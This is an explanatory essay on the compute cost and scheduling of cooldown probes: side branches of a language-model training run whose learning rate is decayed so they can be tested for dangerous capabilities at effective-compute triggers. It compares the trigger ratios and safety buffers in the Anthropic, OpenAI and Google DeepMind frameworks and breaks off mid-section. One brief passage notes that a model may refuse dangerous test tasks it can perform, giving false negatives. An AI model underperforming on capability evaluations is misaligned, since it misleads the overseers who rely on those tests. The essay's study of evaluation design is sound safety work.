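# The compute cost and scheduling of cooldown probes under effective-compute evaluation triggers

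## What a cooldown probe is and why a training run might need one

A cooldown probe is a short side branch of a large language model's training run. Partway through the run, the developer copies the model and trains the copy a little further while lowering its learning rate to near zero. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the model's weights. The developer then tests the copy for dangerous capabilities, such as giving real help with a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems. Meanwhile, the original can keep training at its old learning rate.

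Cooldown probes combine two practices that developed separately. Engineers who train language models already cool side branches to find out how good a half-trained model is. Some AI developers' safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle catastrophic risks, have called for new tests each time effective compute grows fourfold, even if that happens in the middle of training. But a model in the middle of training performs worse than it would if the developer stopped there and finished it properly, so a test then can miss abilities that a short cooldown would reveal. A probe narrows that gap but takes compute. The question is how much compute probes would take at the testing frequency the frameworks have named, and whether that is little enough to make them a standard requirement.

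### Compute, checkpoints and schedules

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) that go into a model. The usual estimate is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, or weights, and $D$ the number of tokens, the word fragments that the model trains on. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) uses this rule to compare models and credits it to Kaplan and colleagues' work of 2020. Two of the six operations are the multiplication and addition that each parameter performs as a token passes forward through the network; about four more go into the backward pass, which works out how to correct the weights. In a mixture-of-experts model each token passes through only part of the network, and $N$ then counts only the active parameters. Beam, a model from the developer Reflection, has 501.3 billion parameters in all, of which 23.4 billion are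 active. The Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts its pretraining data at 23.8 trillion tokens, which by the formula comes to about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP.

During a run, the developer regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights, usually with the state of the optimizer, the algorithm that turns each batch of data into a change in the weights. Training can resume from a checkpoint as if it had never stopped, so it can also resume twice from the same checkpoint, along two different paths.

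Under the cosine learning-rate schedule, long the standard one, the rate rises briefly to a peak and then falls along a cosine curve to near zero at the last step. Ignoring warmup, the rate at step $n$ of a run of $N$ steps is $\tfrac{1}{2}\eta_{\max}(1+\cos(\pi n/N))$. Because the formula depends on $N$, the developer has to choose the run's length before the decay begins. The cosine schedule is still in use; Reflection used it for Beam, with a final rate one thousandth of the peak.

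Hu, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *MiniCPM*, gave the main alternative its name, warmup-stable-decay or WSD. In the notation of Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*, it reads

$$\eta(n)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{n}{N_{\text{warmup}}}\,\eta_{\max} & n<N_{\text{warmup}}\\[2ex] \eta_{\max} & N_{\text{warmup}}\le n\le N-N_{\text{decay}}\\[1ex] f(n,N,N_{\text{decay}})\,\eta_{\max} & n>N-N_{\text{decay}}\end{cases}$$

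where $f$ falls from 1 to 0, or close to it, over the last $N_{\text{decay}}$ steps. The simplest choice is a straight line, $f=(N-n)/N_{\text{decay}}$. The middle line of the formula holds the rate at its peak for as long as the developer likes, and $N$ only needs a value once the decay begins.

That makes the run easy to branch. The trunk is the main run at constant learning rate. The cooldown, also called decay or annealing, is the last phase, in which the learning rate falls. Most papers report its length as the cooldown fraction $\varphi = N_{\text{decay}}/N$, its share of all steps up to the end of the branch. The cooldown ratio $d$ is more convenient for calculating a branch's compute. It divides the cooldown compute by the trunk compute used before the fork, and equals $\varphi/(1-\varphi)$ if every step uses the same amount of compute. A branch that ends at step 1,000,000 after 100,000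 steps of cooldown has $\varphi = 0.10$ and $d \approx 0.11$.

### Why an uncooled checkpoint understates the model

In a WSD run, the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token, falls slowly while the learning rate is constant and then steeply once the cooldown starts. Hu and colleagues saw this in models of 36 million parameters. The loss stayed above that of a cosine run throughout the constant phase, then fell during the short cooldown to the cosine run's final level or below it. They could also return to the checkpoint from before the cooldown, continue training at the high learning rate, cool down again later and match a longer cosine run.

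In *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2024) conjecture that the loss landscape, where each point is one setting of the weights and its height is the loss, resembles a deep valley with steep sides and a river at the bottom that runs gently downhill. In this picture, a high learning rate makes the steps long, and the randomness of the data throws the model from one hillside to the other. The model still makes good progress downstream, but it stays some way up a slope. The measured loss of a checkpoint from the trunk therefore has two parts, the height of the river, which reflects lasting progress, and the height of the model above the river. The cooldown shortens the steps, so the model settles to the valley floor and the second part mostly disappears.

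Decent evidence supports the valley picture, though it comes mostly from small models. Wen and colleagues blended the weights of two stable-phase checkpoints in varying proportions and found that the loss dips in the middle, as height does between two points on opposite hillsides. Between two decay-phase checkpoints, the loss slopes down without a dip. *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay* (Belloni, Noci and Orvieto, 2026) reports the same two shapes in a 160-million-parameter language model and, less expectedly, in a tiny image classifier. *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (Dremov, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) maps the landscape around a cooldown in a 210-million-parameter model and also finds it valley-like.

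This explanation may still be wrong. Belloni and colleagues discuss a rival from Schaipp and co-workers, who noticed that the loss curve of a WSD run closely tracks a bound from convex optimization theory, which assumes a simple bowl-shaped loss and nothing specific to language models. Belloni and colleagues found the loss nearly convex along the optimizer's path, which makes that match less surprising. Whichever explanation is right, a probe depends on the drop in loss itself, which all of these groups observed.

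The branch keeps learning from new tokens as it cools, although the valley picture can suggest that cooling only uncovers what the checkpoint already contained. By the end, the branch has used $(1+d)$ times the compute spent up to the fork, and in Wen and colleagues' theory it also moves a little further downstream. A probe therefore measures a finished model with slightly more training compute than the checkpoint it came from, which is the safer direction to err in.

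Cosine runs have the same problem in a different form. Hägele and colleagues, following an earlier result by Hoffmann and colleagues, stress that a cosine schedule gives its best loss only at the endpoint it was set for, and that the loss at earlier points understates the model's performance. The learning rate is still at 85% of its peak a quarter of the way through a cosine run, and at 50% halfway through. If a fourfold trigger falls at the end of the run, the previous one would have fallen at the quarter mark. A developer can copy a cosine checkpoint and cool the copy early, but probes from different points in the run start from different learning rates, which makes them harder to compare.

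The understatement looks modest when measured in loss. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that annealing improved the final loss by a consistent 2.45%, though in an unusual class of model that fills in text in parallel instead of writing it left to right. Test scores can change more noticeably. In *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) describe evaluation scores that rose sharply when the final pretraining cooldown of their Japanese models began after about 10 trillion tokens, most of all on a set of multi-step reasoning problems and one of school mathematics. Hägele and colleagues found that some benchmarks rose during the cooldown of a one-billion-parameter model and others did not. None of these teams measured a dangerous capability, so it is an open question whether dangerous capabilities would rise like the mathematics scores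 or stay flat like some of the benchmarks.

### Effective compute and evaluation triggers

Raw FLOP is a poor measure for comparing models trained several years apart, because better algorithms and data produce more capable models with the same amount of computation. Effective compute corrects for this. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy, Version 1.0* (September 2023) defines it as roughly the compute a model would have needed without any improvements to pretraining or fine-tuning techniques, and tracks it through measures of capability such as test-set loss.

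Reflection's engineers use a formula that shows how the conversion can work. They train a ladder of small models on a baseline recipe and fit a curve $L_{\text{base}}(C)=aC^{b}+c$ that predicts loss from compute. If a new recipe reaches loss $L$ with compute $C$, they read off the curve how much compute the baseline would have needed for the same loss, and divide:

$$\text{CE}=\frac{L_{\text{base}}^{-1}(L)}{C}$$

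Suppose the new recipe uses $2\times10^{24}$ FLOP and the baseline would have needed $3\times10^{24}$ FLOP to match it. The compute efficiency is 1.5, and the effective compute, measured against that baseline, is $3\times10^{24}$ FLOP.

The learning rate also affects estimates of effective compute. If a developer estimates effective compute by comparing the loss of an uncooled checkpoint with a curve fitted to finished models, the estimate will be too low and the test will be triggered too late. If loss fell as compute to the power −0.05, with no floor, a loss gap of 2.45% would correspond to a factor of about 1.6 in compute. The exponent is assumed and the gap comes from another kind of model, so this figure only illustrates that a small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in compute. A developer can avoid the error by counting FLOP and multiplying by an efficiency factor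 measured on finished models.

An evaluation trigger is a rule that sets when the next round of dangerous-capability tests is due. The triggers discussed here depend on growth in effective compute, and the trigger ratio $r$ is the factor by which effective compute must grow after one round before the next is due. Anthropic's first policy and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) both set $r=4$. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which supersedes both, is organised around periodic Risk Reports. Outside reviewers, at least, still use effective compute as a measure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades developers partly on whether they tie the frequency of evaluation to growth in effective compute or to fixed periods of time.

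One reason to test a model during training, rather than wait a few weeks for the finished one, is that loss gives little warning of new abilities. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) notes that loss declines smoothly while a particular ability can arrive abruptly. Another reason is that someone can steal the weights from the first checkpoint on. Anthropic conceded in 2023 that mid-training tests are hard to do well, since the model has not yet been through its fine-tuning stages and its performance may not grow in step with compute. Fine-tuning the checkpoint before the test addresses the first difficulty. Cooling the checkpoint, which means training it briefly while lowering the learning rate, addresses a further one by removing the extra loss that a high learning rate causes.

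### One probe from fork to decision

When the trunk reaches the compute at which a test is due, the developer forks the run by copying the latest checkpoint, both weights and optimizer state, to a separate group of processors. The trunk can keep training unless the developer has decided to pause it until the results are in.

On the branch, training continues while the learning rate falls along the chosen curve $f$ to near zero. The result is a finished base model, which predicts text well but has had little training in following instructions or using tools. A tester who questioned it directly would learn little about what a determined person could get from it. Before testing, the developer therefore uses fine-tuning, prompting and tooling to bring out what the model can do, a process called elicitation. The developer also has to make sure that the model does not refuse the test tasks. Anthropic's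 2023 policy warns that a model trained to be harmless may decline a dangerous task that it is able to carry out, producing a false negative.

Then come the evaluations, and after them a decision. If the results stay clear of the warning level, the trunk continues to the next trigger. If they do not, the developer pauses the trunk or puts stronger security and safeguards in place before going on. In either case the branch has done its work, and the trunk never went through a cooldown. (Wen and colleagues propose a variant in which training resumes from the cooled model itself at the full learning rate, so that the compute spent on cooling is not lost. In their tests on models of up to 1.2 billion parameters it beat ordinary WSD at equal compute. It gives up the untouched trunk, however.)

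If the trunk keeps training during the cooldown and testing, its compute will have grown by the time the result arrives. The run-ahead is the factor by which it grows between the fork and the result. For example, if the fork happened at $1.0\times10^{24}$ FLOP and the trunk has reached $1.3\times10^{24}$ when the testers report, the run-ahead is 1.3. The safety buffer, which is the margin in effective compute between the last model the developer evaluated and the level thought dangerous, has to be large enough to cover the run-ahead. Anthropic's first policy aimed for a sixfold buffer, wider than its fourfold interval between evaluations, so that training could continue during the tests.

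The first half of this sequence is established practice. Liu and colleagues did it three times in the first phase of training their 8-billion-parameter model, with branches that finished cooling at about 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 trillion tokens. Scores improved rapidly in each branch once the decay began. They rejected the cosine schedule because their token budget might change and because they wanted to compare checkpoints at several scales, which is close to what a safety tester wants. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes dedicated decay runs as the conventional way to judge an intermediate checkpoint, and *WSM* (2025) describes them as compute-intensive. Both recommend averaging several checkpoints instead, which takes less compute.

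*Olmo 3* (2025) describes the closest published procedure to the whole sequence, called integration tests. Each test consisted of annealing a model on a candidate data mix, giving it a quick round of instruction tuning and scoring it on the evaluations meant for finished models. The five major rounds of tests were used to choose training data, and they followed the arrival of new candidate data, not the growth of compute.

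No developer appears to have publicly reported running dangerous-capability evaluations on cooled branches at scheduled points in a training run. That use of the technique is a proposal, so any figure for the compute it needs has to be calculated.

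## When an evaluation falls due under an effective-compute trigger

Three AI developers have published a trigger ratio: 4 for Anthropic, 2 for OpenAI and 6 for Google DeepMind. All three have since replaced the documents that contained these numbers. The numbers are still the best guide to how often a run would need a cooldown probe, but the wording around them matters almost as much because it determines whether a run in progress counts, which model growth is measured from and how long the developer has to complete the test.

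### Anthropic's fourfold rule, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's first policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, required the company to test its models for the next level of dangerous capability after every fourfold jump in effective compute, "including if this occurs mid-training", and also every three months. The three-month rule covered progress unrelated to pretraining compute, such as better prompting methods or new tools, which can make an existing model more dangerous without further training. Anthropic thought that higher levels of risk might call for more frequent tests, and gave testing after every twofold jump as an example.

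The sixfold safety buffer in the same policy fixed how early the tests had to raise a warning. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at effective compute $T$, and the tests give a warning for any model within a factor $B$ of that point, that is, from $T/B$ upwards. In the worst case the developer tests a model just below $T/B$ and sees no warning. The next test falls due at $rT/B$. If the trunk keeps training, and grows by a run-ahead of $\rho$ before the result arrives, it will have reached $r\rho T/B$. That is no higher than $T$ only if

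$$r\rho \le B.$$

With $r=4$ and $B=6$, the run-ahead can be as high as 1.5. The trunk's total compute could grow by 50% after the fork, and the result would still arrive in time.

Version 2.0, of 15 October 2024, kept the factor of 4 but changed its role. Anthropic would first assess whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through comprehensive testing. A model qualified if its effective compute, judged by automated tests in risk-relevant domains, was at least four times as high, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing, although the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could order it. The rule no longer mentioned the middle of training, but in a footnote Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining.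 The tests and the decision should ideally be complete within about a month of the model reaching the threshold.

Anthropic extended the calendar interval from three months to six but left the compute ratio unchanged. According to its changelog, the shorter interval made teams put frequent evaluations ahead of more thorough testing and better methods. This is the best evidence on record that a testing schedule can be too tight, though it concerns staff time, not compute.

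The same revision removed the sixfold buffer and a rule on how much compute to spend on elicitation. Anthropic replaced the buffer with a promise to estimate informally how the model would perform by the next round of tests. It still hoped to set a precise buffer, but did not think the science of evaluation was mature enough to determine its size. That is a fair reason not to fix $B$, but without a figure for $B$ the inequality above does not limit the run-ahead, and the revised text sets no other limit on how far a trunk may train while the testers work. The only numerical control left was discretionary. If a model came out just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could restrict further training to less than the default fourfold increase.

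Version 2.2, of May 2025, kept the 4x and six-month marks. It also contained a stricter rule for when a model turns out to need the ASL-3 Security Standard, Anthropic's stronger protection against theft of the weights, before that protection is ready. Anthropic would then compare any model in pretraining with the one that needed the protection, and pause the run if the new model's capabilities were comparable or greater. The policy defines "comparable or greater" as 1x or more in effective compute, so the rule amounts to a trigger with a ratio of 1 for unfinished runs.

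Version 3.0 dropped the compute trigger in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for restructuring the policy: test results had proved too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and no company could meet the highest requirements alone. The announcement does not discuss the 4x rule, but the first reason bears on timing because Anthropic adds that more powerful models are available by the time a long study, such as a trial in a biology laboratory, finishes. A probe every 4x cannot shorten such a study.

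Under version 3.4, of July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers released models, as well as models in internal use that Anthropic judges to pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. Between reports, Anthropic publishes an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of concluding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of either kind. These requirements don't cover a half-trained model that nobody is using, unless Anthropic chooses to include it.

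The new schedule is not obviously slower than the old one. In a footnote on the pace of progress, Anthropic gives the example of a year in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple, so that effective compute grows ninefold. At that rate, a 4x trigger would fall due about every seven and a half months, a 2x trigger just under every four, and a 6x trigger about every ten. Reports every three to six months would be more frequent than evaluations under a 4x or 6x trigger. However, the report dates depend on the calendar rather than on growth in effective compute. That growth is far faster within a single run than the yearly average, and a 100-day run could start and finish between two reports.

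### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the European Union

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dated 18 December 2023, sets the lowest ratio. OpenAI committed to evaluating its models as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability, before, during and after training, including after any increase of more than 2x in effective compute or any major algorithmic breakthrough. A later passage mentions periodic evaluations of checkpoints during training runs. OpenAI did not define effective compute or say which earlier model the doubling starts from, so a developer applying the rule would have to decide both. The choice of starting model can shift the evaluation date considerably, because the last model released may have much less effective compute than the last one tested. OpenAI set no numerical buffer, relying instead on forecasts of risk and a monthly report to its internal Safety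 Advisory Group.

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the beta in April 2025.

In version 1.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind said it was "aiming to evaluate" its models at every 6x increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious* correctly points out that this is an aim, not a commitment, which matters when citing the 6x figure as a precedent.

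Google DeepMind also specified the buffer. Its early-warning tests were to give an alert before a model came within 6x in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of a "critical capability level", at which the model may pose a severe risk. Here $r$ and $B$ are both 6, so $r\rho\le B$ leaves a run-ahead of exactly 1. In the worst case, a model that narrowly avoided an alert would reach the critical level just as the next test fell due. The developer would have to pause the trunk during the test, or design the tests to alert earlier than the framework specified.

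Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* dates version 1.0 to 17 May 2024 and version 2.0 to 4 February 2025. The company had planned to have the first version working by early 2025, so it replaced the document at about the time it expected to start applying it. According to the summary in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), the second version requires evaluations of how close a model is to the critical levels. Google DeepMind (2025) still calls early-warning evaluations the core of its process in the third version, and adds broader assessments in which the company decides explicitly whether a risk is acceptable. The current edition, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), is version 3.1, dated 17 April.

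European rules don't set a number either. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter calls for lighter evaluations at suitable trigger points throughout a model's life. Each signatory chooses its own trigger points and justifies them in its safety framework. It may define them by training compute, time or stage of development. Either a 4x rule or a purely calendar-based one would fit the Code.

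### From a ratio to a step in the run

To turn a trigger ratio $r$ into a date, the developer also needs $E_0$, the effective compute of the last evaluated model, and $a$, the efficiency multiplier of the new run (the CE in Reflection's formula). Both must refer to the same baseline recipe. If $E_0$ is in FLOP of the 2024 recipe, $a$ must be the new recipe's efficiency relative to the 2024 recipe.

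After $C$ FLOP of training, the new model has effective compute $aC$. Trigger number $k$ falls where that equals $r^kE_0$, so the physical compute at the trigger is

$$C_k=\frac{r^kE_0}{a}.$$

The rule $C\approx 6ND$ converts this into tokens, $D_k=C_k/(6N)$, and dividing by the number of tokens in a batch gives the training step.

For example, suppose the last evaluated model has $E_0=2\times10^{24}$ FLOP and the new recipe is twice as efficient, so $a=2$. The new model has 50 billion active parameters, and the developer plans to end the run at ten times the old model's effective compute, or $2\times10^{25}$ FLOP. This takes $10^{25}$ FLOP of physical compute, or about 33 trillion tokens. With $r=4$, the first trigger falls at $4\times2\times10^{24}/2=4\times10^{24}$ FLOP of physical compute. The run reaches that point 40% of the way through, after 13.3 trillion tokens, or about 667,000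 steps with batches of 20 million tokens. The second trigger, at an effective compute of $16E_0$, would fall after the run has ended.

We can calculate where each trigger falls as a share of the run without any of these details. If the run ends at $G$ times $E_0$, trigger $k$ falls at a fraction $r^k/G$ of the total compute. For $G=10$, a ratio of 2 gives triggers at 20%, 40% and 80% of the run, a ratio of 4 gives one at 40%, and a ratio of 6 gives one at 60%. The number of triggers is $\ln G/\ln r$, rounded down, so a run that ends just short of $r\times E_0$ has none. These figures assume that every model in the series counts from the same $E_0$ and that $a$ stays constant.

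Lowering the ratio from 6 to 4 therefore adds no compute in this example, because either ratio produces one probe, and the lower ratio only moves it earlier. Lowering it from 4 to 2 triples the number of probes. These results depend heavily on $G$. At $G=5$, a ratio of 4 still gives one trigger, at 80% of the run, but a ratio of 6 gives none.

Under the 4x rule, the finished model ends at 2.5 times the effective compute of the point where the probe forked. Under a literal reading of Anthropic's 2024 text, it would not count as notably more capable than the probe, so the compute rule alone would not require a comprehensive test of the model that customers use. The six-month rule or the Responsible Scaling Officer might still require one. A developer that wanted to test the finished model regardless would need a separate rule requiring it.

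Time can be a tighter constraint than compute. If the example run takes 100 days at a steady rate, the 4x trigger falls on day 40. Under the run-ahead of 1.5 in Anthropic's first policy, the developer would have until day 60 to finish the cooldown, elicitation, tests and decision. The month that Anthropic allowed itself in 2024 would end on day 70, when the trunk had reached $7E_0$ and the run-ahead was 1.75, so on a run this fast the later deadline would exceed the earlier buffer. With a ratio of 2, the triggers fall on days 20, 40 and 80, and a month-long assessment that began on day 20 would still be going on when the second fell due. At that ratio, though, the sixfold buffer would allow a longer run-ahead of 3, because $r\rho\le 6$.

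The cooldown adds some compute, and none of the policies addresses how to count it. If the developer forks at $4E_0$ with a cooldown ratio of 0.11, the model testers receive has about $4.4E_0$. To test a model at exactly $4E_0$, the developer has to fork at $4E_0/1.11$, or 36% of the way through the run. Forking early is the more cautious reading, because the branch is then ready for elicitation when the trunk reaches the trigger rather than some days later. For the same reason, counting the next interval from the trunk's compute at the fork is safer than counting it from the branch's slightly larger total.

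The formula also assumes that $a$ stays constant throughout the run. Developers often change the data during training, and better data late in the run raises $a$. They usually measure $a$ on small models, and if a technique helps large models more than small ones, the figure will be too low. An error in $a$ shifts the trigger by the same factor. If $a$ is really 2 and the developer uses 1.6, the first trigger comes at $5\times10^{24}$ FLOP instead of $4\times10^{24}$, and the test takes place after a fivefold increase in effective compute.

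Compute spent after pretraining also counts, and Anthropic's 2023 rule covered fine-tuning as well as training. If pretraining ended at $3.5E_0$ and reinforcement learning then added 20% more compute at the same efficiency, the run would cross the 4x trigger during reinforcement learning, where there is no constant-rate pretraining trunk to branch from.

### Why a trigger based on loss comes late

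Counting FLOP and multiplying by $a$ is only one way to track effective compute. The definitions in the frameworks point to others. Anthropic's first example was test-set loss. From 2024 it defined a $K$-fold increase as an improvement on relevant tasks equal to what the baseline model would gain from $K$ times the training compute, and planned to follow this during pretraining on a weighted mix of datasets in areas such as coding and science. Google DeepMind described a single metric that uses scaling laws to combine model size, dataset size, compute and algorithmic progress, and estimated that 6x in effective compute corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times larger. (If parameters and tokens grow in step, compute grows as the square of model size, and the square root of 6 is 2.45.)

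Unlike counting FLOP, measuring performance captures improvements that nobody thought to include in $a$. But estimating effective compute from the loss of an uncooled trunk gives too low a value, as noted earlier, and so delays the trigger.

The delay can be long because loss changes so slowly with compute. Suppose again that the loss of a finished model is proportional to $C^{-0.05}$. Cutting the loss by 2% then takes about one and a half times the compute. If the trunk's loss is too high by a fraction $\varepsilon$, a curve fitted to finished models returns an effective compute that is too low by a factor of

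$$m=(1+\varepsilon)^{1/0.05}=(1+\varepsilon)^{20}.$$

For a gap of 1% the factor is 1.22, for 2% it is 1.49 and for 3% it is 1.81. The trigger goes off when the apparent growth reaches $r$, at which point the true growth is $m\times r$. In the run that ends at $10E_0$, a gap of 2% has these effects:

| Trigger ratio | Test falls due | Test takes place if loss reads 2% high |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20%, 40% and 80% of the run | 30% and 59%; the third never |
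| 4 | 40% | 59% |
| 6 | 60% | 89% |

Under the 4x rule, the test would start at $5.9E_0$. Almost all of a sixfold buffer would then be used up before the cooldown began, since $mr\rho\le B$ leaves a run-ahead of only 1.01. The pause rule in Anthropic's 2025 policy would have the same problem. It compares a model in pretraining with a finished one, and an uncooled trunk would appear to match the finished model only once it was already 50% ahead.

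Both the 2% gap and the exponent are assumptions. With an exponent of 0.1, the same gap would give a factor of 1.22. Real loss curves also flatten towards a floor, the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, so each further percentage point takes more compute as a model approaches it. If half the loss were floor and the rest fell as $C^{-0.1}$, a 2% gap in the total would be a 4% gap in the part that can still fall, giving a factor of $1.04^{10}$, or 1.48. An exponent of 0.05 is therefore a reasonable stand-in for a steeper curve with a floor. The size of the gap is less certain and depends on the learning rate, so a developer would have to measure it on its own models.

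Tracking task scores instead of loss may not help. Liu and colleagues saw reasoning and mathematics scores rise sharply in the final cooldown of their Japanese models, and these subjects are close to the ones Anthropic planned to track. If scores improve more than loss does when the learning rate falls, a trigger based on scores would come even later.

One remedy is to measure both the old model and the new one from uncooled checkpoints. If both losses are 2% too high, the two errors cancel and the ratio comes out right. This works best when the two runs use the same peak learning rate and batch size, which successive generations of models often do not. It fails if the old measurement comes from a cooled probe, as most would in a programme of regular probes. However, the developer can use the first probe to correct later readings from the same trunk. They can compare the probe's loss with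 that of the checkpoint it forked from, subtract the improvement expected from the new tokens, and apply the remaining gap to the later readings. In a cosine run the gap shrinks as the learning rate falls, so one measurement would not be enough for the whole run.

Counting FLOP avoids this problem, but some error remains because $a$ is estimated by comparing losses, and those comparisons have the same twentyfold sensitivity. The compared models have all finished their cooldown, so this error is mostly noise. A 0.2% error in a loss measurement would shift $a$ by about 4%, which a safety buffer can cover.

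The two methods work well together if the developer tests as soon as either one puts effective compute at $4E_0$. The FLOP count sets the scheduled date, and the trunk's loss serves as a check on it. Without a cooldown, that loss is too high and so understates effective compute. If the estimate from the loss reaches $4E_0$ before the scheduled date, the true figure is probably higher still, and the developer's value for $a$ is probably too low.

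## Choosing the length, shape and data of the cooldown

When a trigger is reached, the developer must choose how many steps the branch's cooldown lasts, what curve its learning rate follows, and what text the model trains on during it. The length determines most of the branch's compute, and all three choices affect how closely the cooled model resembles the one the developer would eventually release. In the published experiments, changing the data affects test scores much more than changing the length, and the choice between sensible curves has almost no effect.

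### How long the cooldown has to be

A cooldown has to last long enough for the model to lose the noise it picked up at the high learning rate. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws*, work with a formula that shows why. Up to constant factors, the excess loss $\Delta L$ after $n$ steps (the loss above the lowest achievable) is

$$\Delta L(n)\approx S(t_n)+\sum_{i<n}\eta_i^{2}\,K(t_n-t_i),$$

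where $\eta_i$ is the learning rate at step $i$ and $t_n$ is the sum of all learning rates before step $n$. The term $S$ is what the model has yet to learn, and it shrinks as $t$ grows. The sum is the noise. Each step adds noise in proportion to the square of its learning rate, and the kernel $K$ shrinks that noise as later steps add to $t$. Lowering the rate therefore reduces new noise but also slows the forgetting of old noise. If the rate dropped to zero at once, the trunk's noise would stay in the model. The formula comes from kernel regression, a far simpler problem than language modelling, although earlier work found that it also describes the loss of language models in pretraining.

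The common advice to cool for 10 to 20% of all steps comes from Hägele and colleagues, who varied the cooldown fraction in a model with 124 million parameters. The cooled model overtook a cosine run of equal length once the fraction reached between 10 and 20%. The gains levelled off around 20%, and cooling over most of the run added almost no further improvement.

The fraction they needed fell as runs grew longer. In a run of 200,000 steps, or about 20 billion tokens, a cooldown of 10,000 steps (5%) almost matched cosine. They concluded that less than 20% can be enough in a long run if the absolute number of steps is large enough. Their biggest comparison of lengths supports this. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on 460 billion tokens with a linear cooldown over 5, 10 or 20% of the steps, and the average benchmark scores were 47.84, 47.98 and 47.92. This is weaker evidence than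 it looks, because a model this small can barely do some of the tests. All three versions scored just under 32% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, where guessing would give 25%.

In *IMU-1* (2026), a report on small language models, only a 20% cooldown matched cosine, at a loss of 3.125, while 30% gave 3.172 and 10% gave 3.234. The model without any cooldown reached 3.188, so on these figures a 10% cooldown was worse than none. None of the other experiments shows a similar pattern. The figures are training losses, and all are multiples of 1/64 to three decimals, which suggests coarse rounding. Noise is a more likely explanation than a sharp optimum at 20%. The required length does depend on the setting, though. Belloni and colleagues found that their small image classifier needed a cooldown of at least 35% to match cosine.

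The best cooldown fraction also depends on the trunk's learning rate. *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) uses a bound from convex optimization theory to calculate that the best fraction is 1, a linear decline over the whole run, if a developer can tune the rate freely. At a fixed rate, a shorter cooldown can be best. *Asymptotic Risk of Learning-Rate Schedules for Least-Squares Regression with Discretely Distributed Features* (2026) also derives an optimum of 1, for a simpler problem.

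A full decline cannot be used for probes because it has no constant-rate trunk to branch from, but it shows how little is lost with a 20% cooldown. Schaipp and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model for 50,000 steps and reached a loss of 2.9535 with the full decline and 2.9660 with the best 20% cooldown. In their longer runs, a difference of 0.01 corresponded to 6 or 7% more training, so the difference of 0.0125 here is worth perhaps 8%, well within a sixfold safety buffer.

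In a probe, the branch inherits its learning rate from a trunk that the developer tuned for the whole run. According to Schaipp and colleagues, the best rate falls with the inverse square root of the run's length. A branch that ends 40% of the way through would ideally have trained at about 1.6 times the trunk's rate ($1/\sqrt{0.4}$), and a rate that is too low favours a shorter cooldown. If the developer extends the run beyond its planned length, the trunk's rate is too high and later branches need longer cooldowns. In the team's simulation, doubling the run raised the best cooldown fraction from 20% to about 60%. Ignoring this did little harm in practice, raising the loss by about 0.01 in models of 124 and 210 million parameters that trained for two or four times as long as planned.

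Li, Wang and colleagues find a different optimum because they cap the learning rate at the highest stable value. On hard tasks, the best schedule keeps the learning rate at the cap for most of the run, and the cooldown fraction shrinks as the run gets longer. Their exponents imply that this fraction falls no faster than the inverse square root of the number of steps, so the number of cooldown steps still has to grow. If 100,000 cooldown steps were right for a run of one million, a run of three million would need at least about 173,000.

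That casts some doubt on the later branches in the best-documented production run. Liu and colleagues cooled all three branches of their 8.6-billion-parameter model for the same 100,000 steps, or about 210 billion tokens. The cooldown was 10% of training for the branch that ended at 2.1 trillion tokens, 5% for the one at 4.2 trillion and 3.3% for the one at 6.3 trillion. They do not report cooling the same checkpoints for longer, so the later branches may have fallen short of what the model could do. There is a hint of this in their pilot runs, where a proxy model trained for 500,000 steps, or about 2 trillion tokens, kept improving with longer cooldowns over the whole range they tried.

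Their mixture-of-experts model used batches twice as large as their other model's and cooled for half as many steps, so both trained on the same number of tokens during the cooldown. The branch that ended at 6.3 trillion tokens became the finished model of the first training phase, and the second phase continued from it. If the branch had been only a probe, training would have continued from the uncooled trunk.

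### Which curve to follow

Let $x$ run from 0 at the start of the cooldown to 1 at the end. The two most common curves are the straight line, $f=1-x$, and $f=1-\sqrt{x}$, which drops quickly at first and then levels out. Hägele and colleagues found that $1-\sqrt{x}$ consistently ended at a lower loss than the straight line in small models, and that the gap grew with run length, up to 200,000 steps. On benchmarks, their one-billion-parameter model scored almost the same with either curve. After 100 billion tokens, it averaged 46.23 with $1-\sqrt{x}$ and 46.20 with the straight line. After 460 billion tokens and a 5% cooldown, the averages were 47.91 and 47.84.

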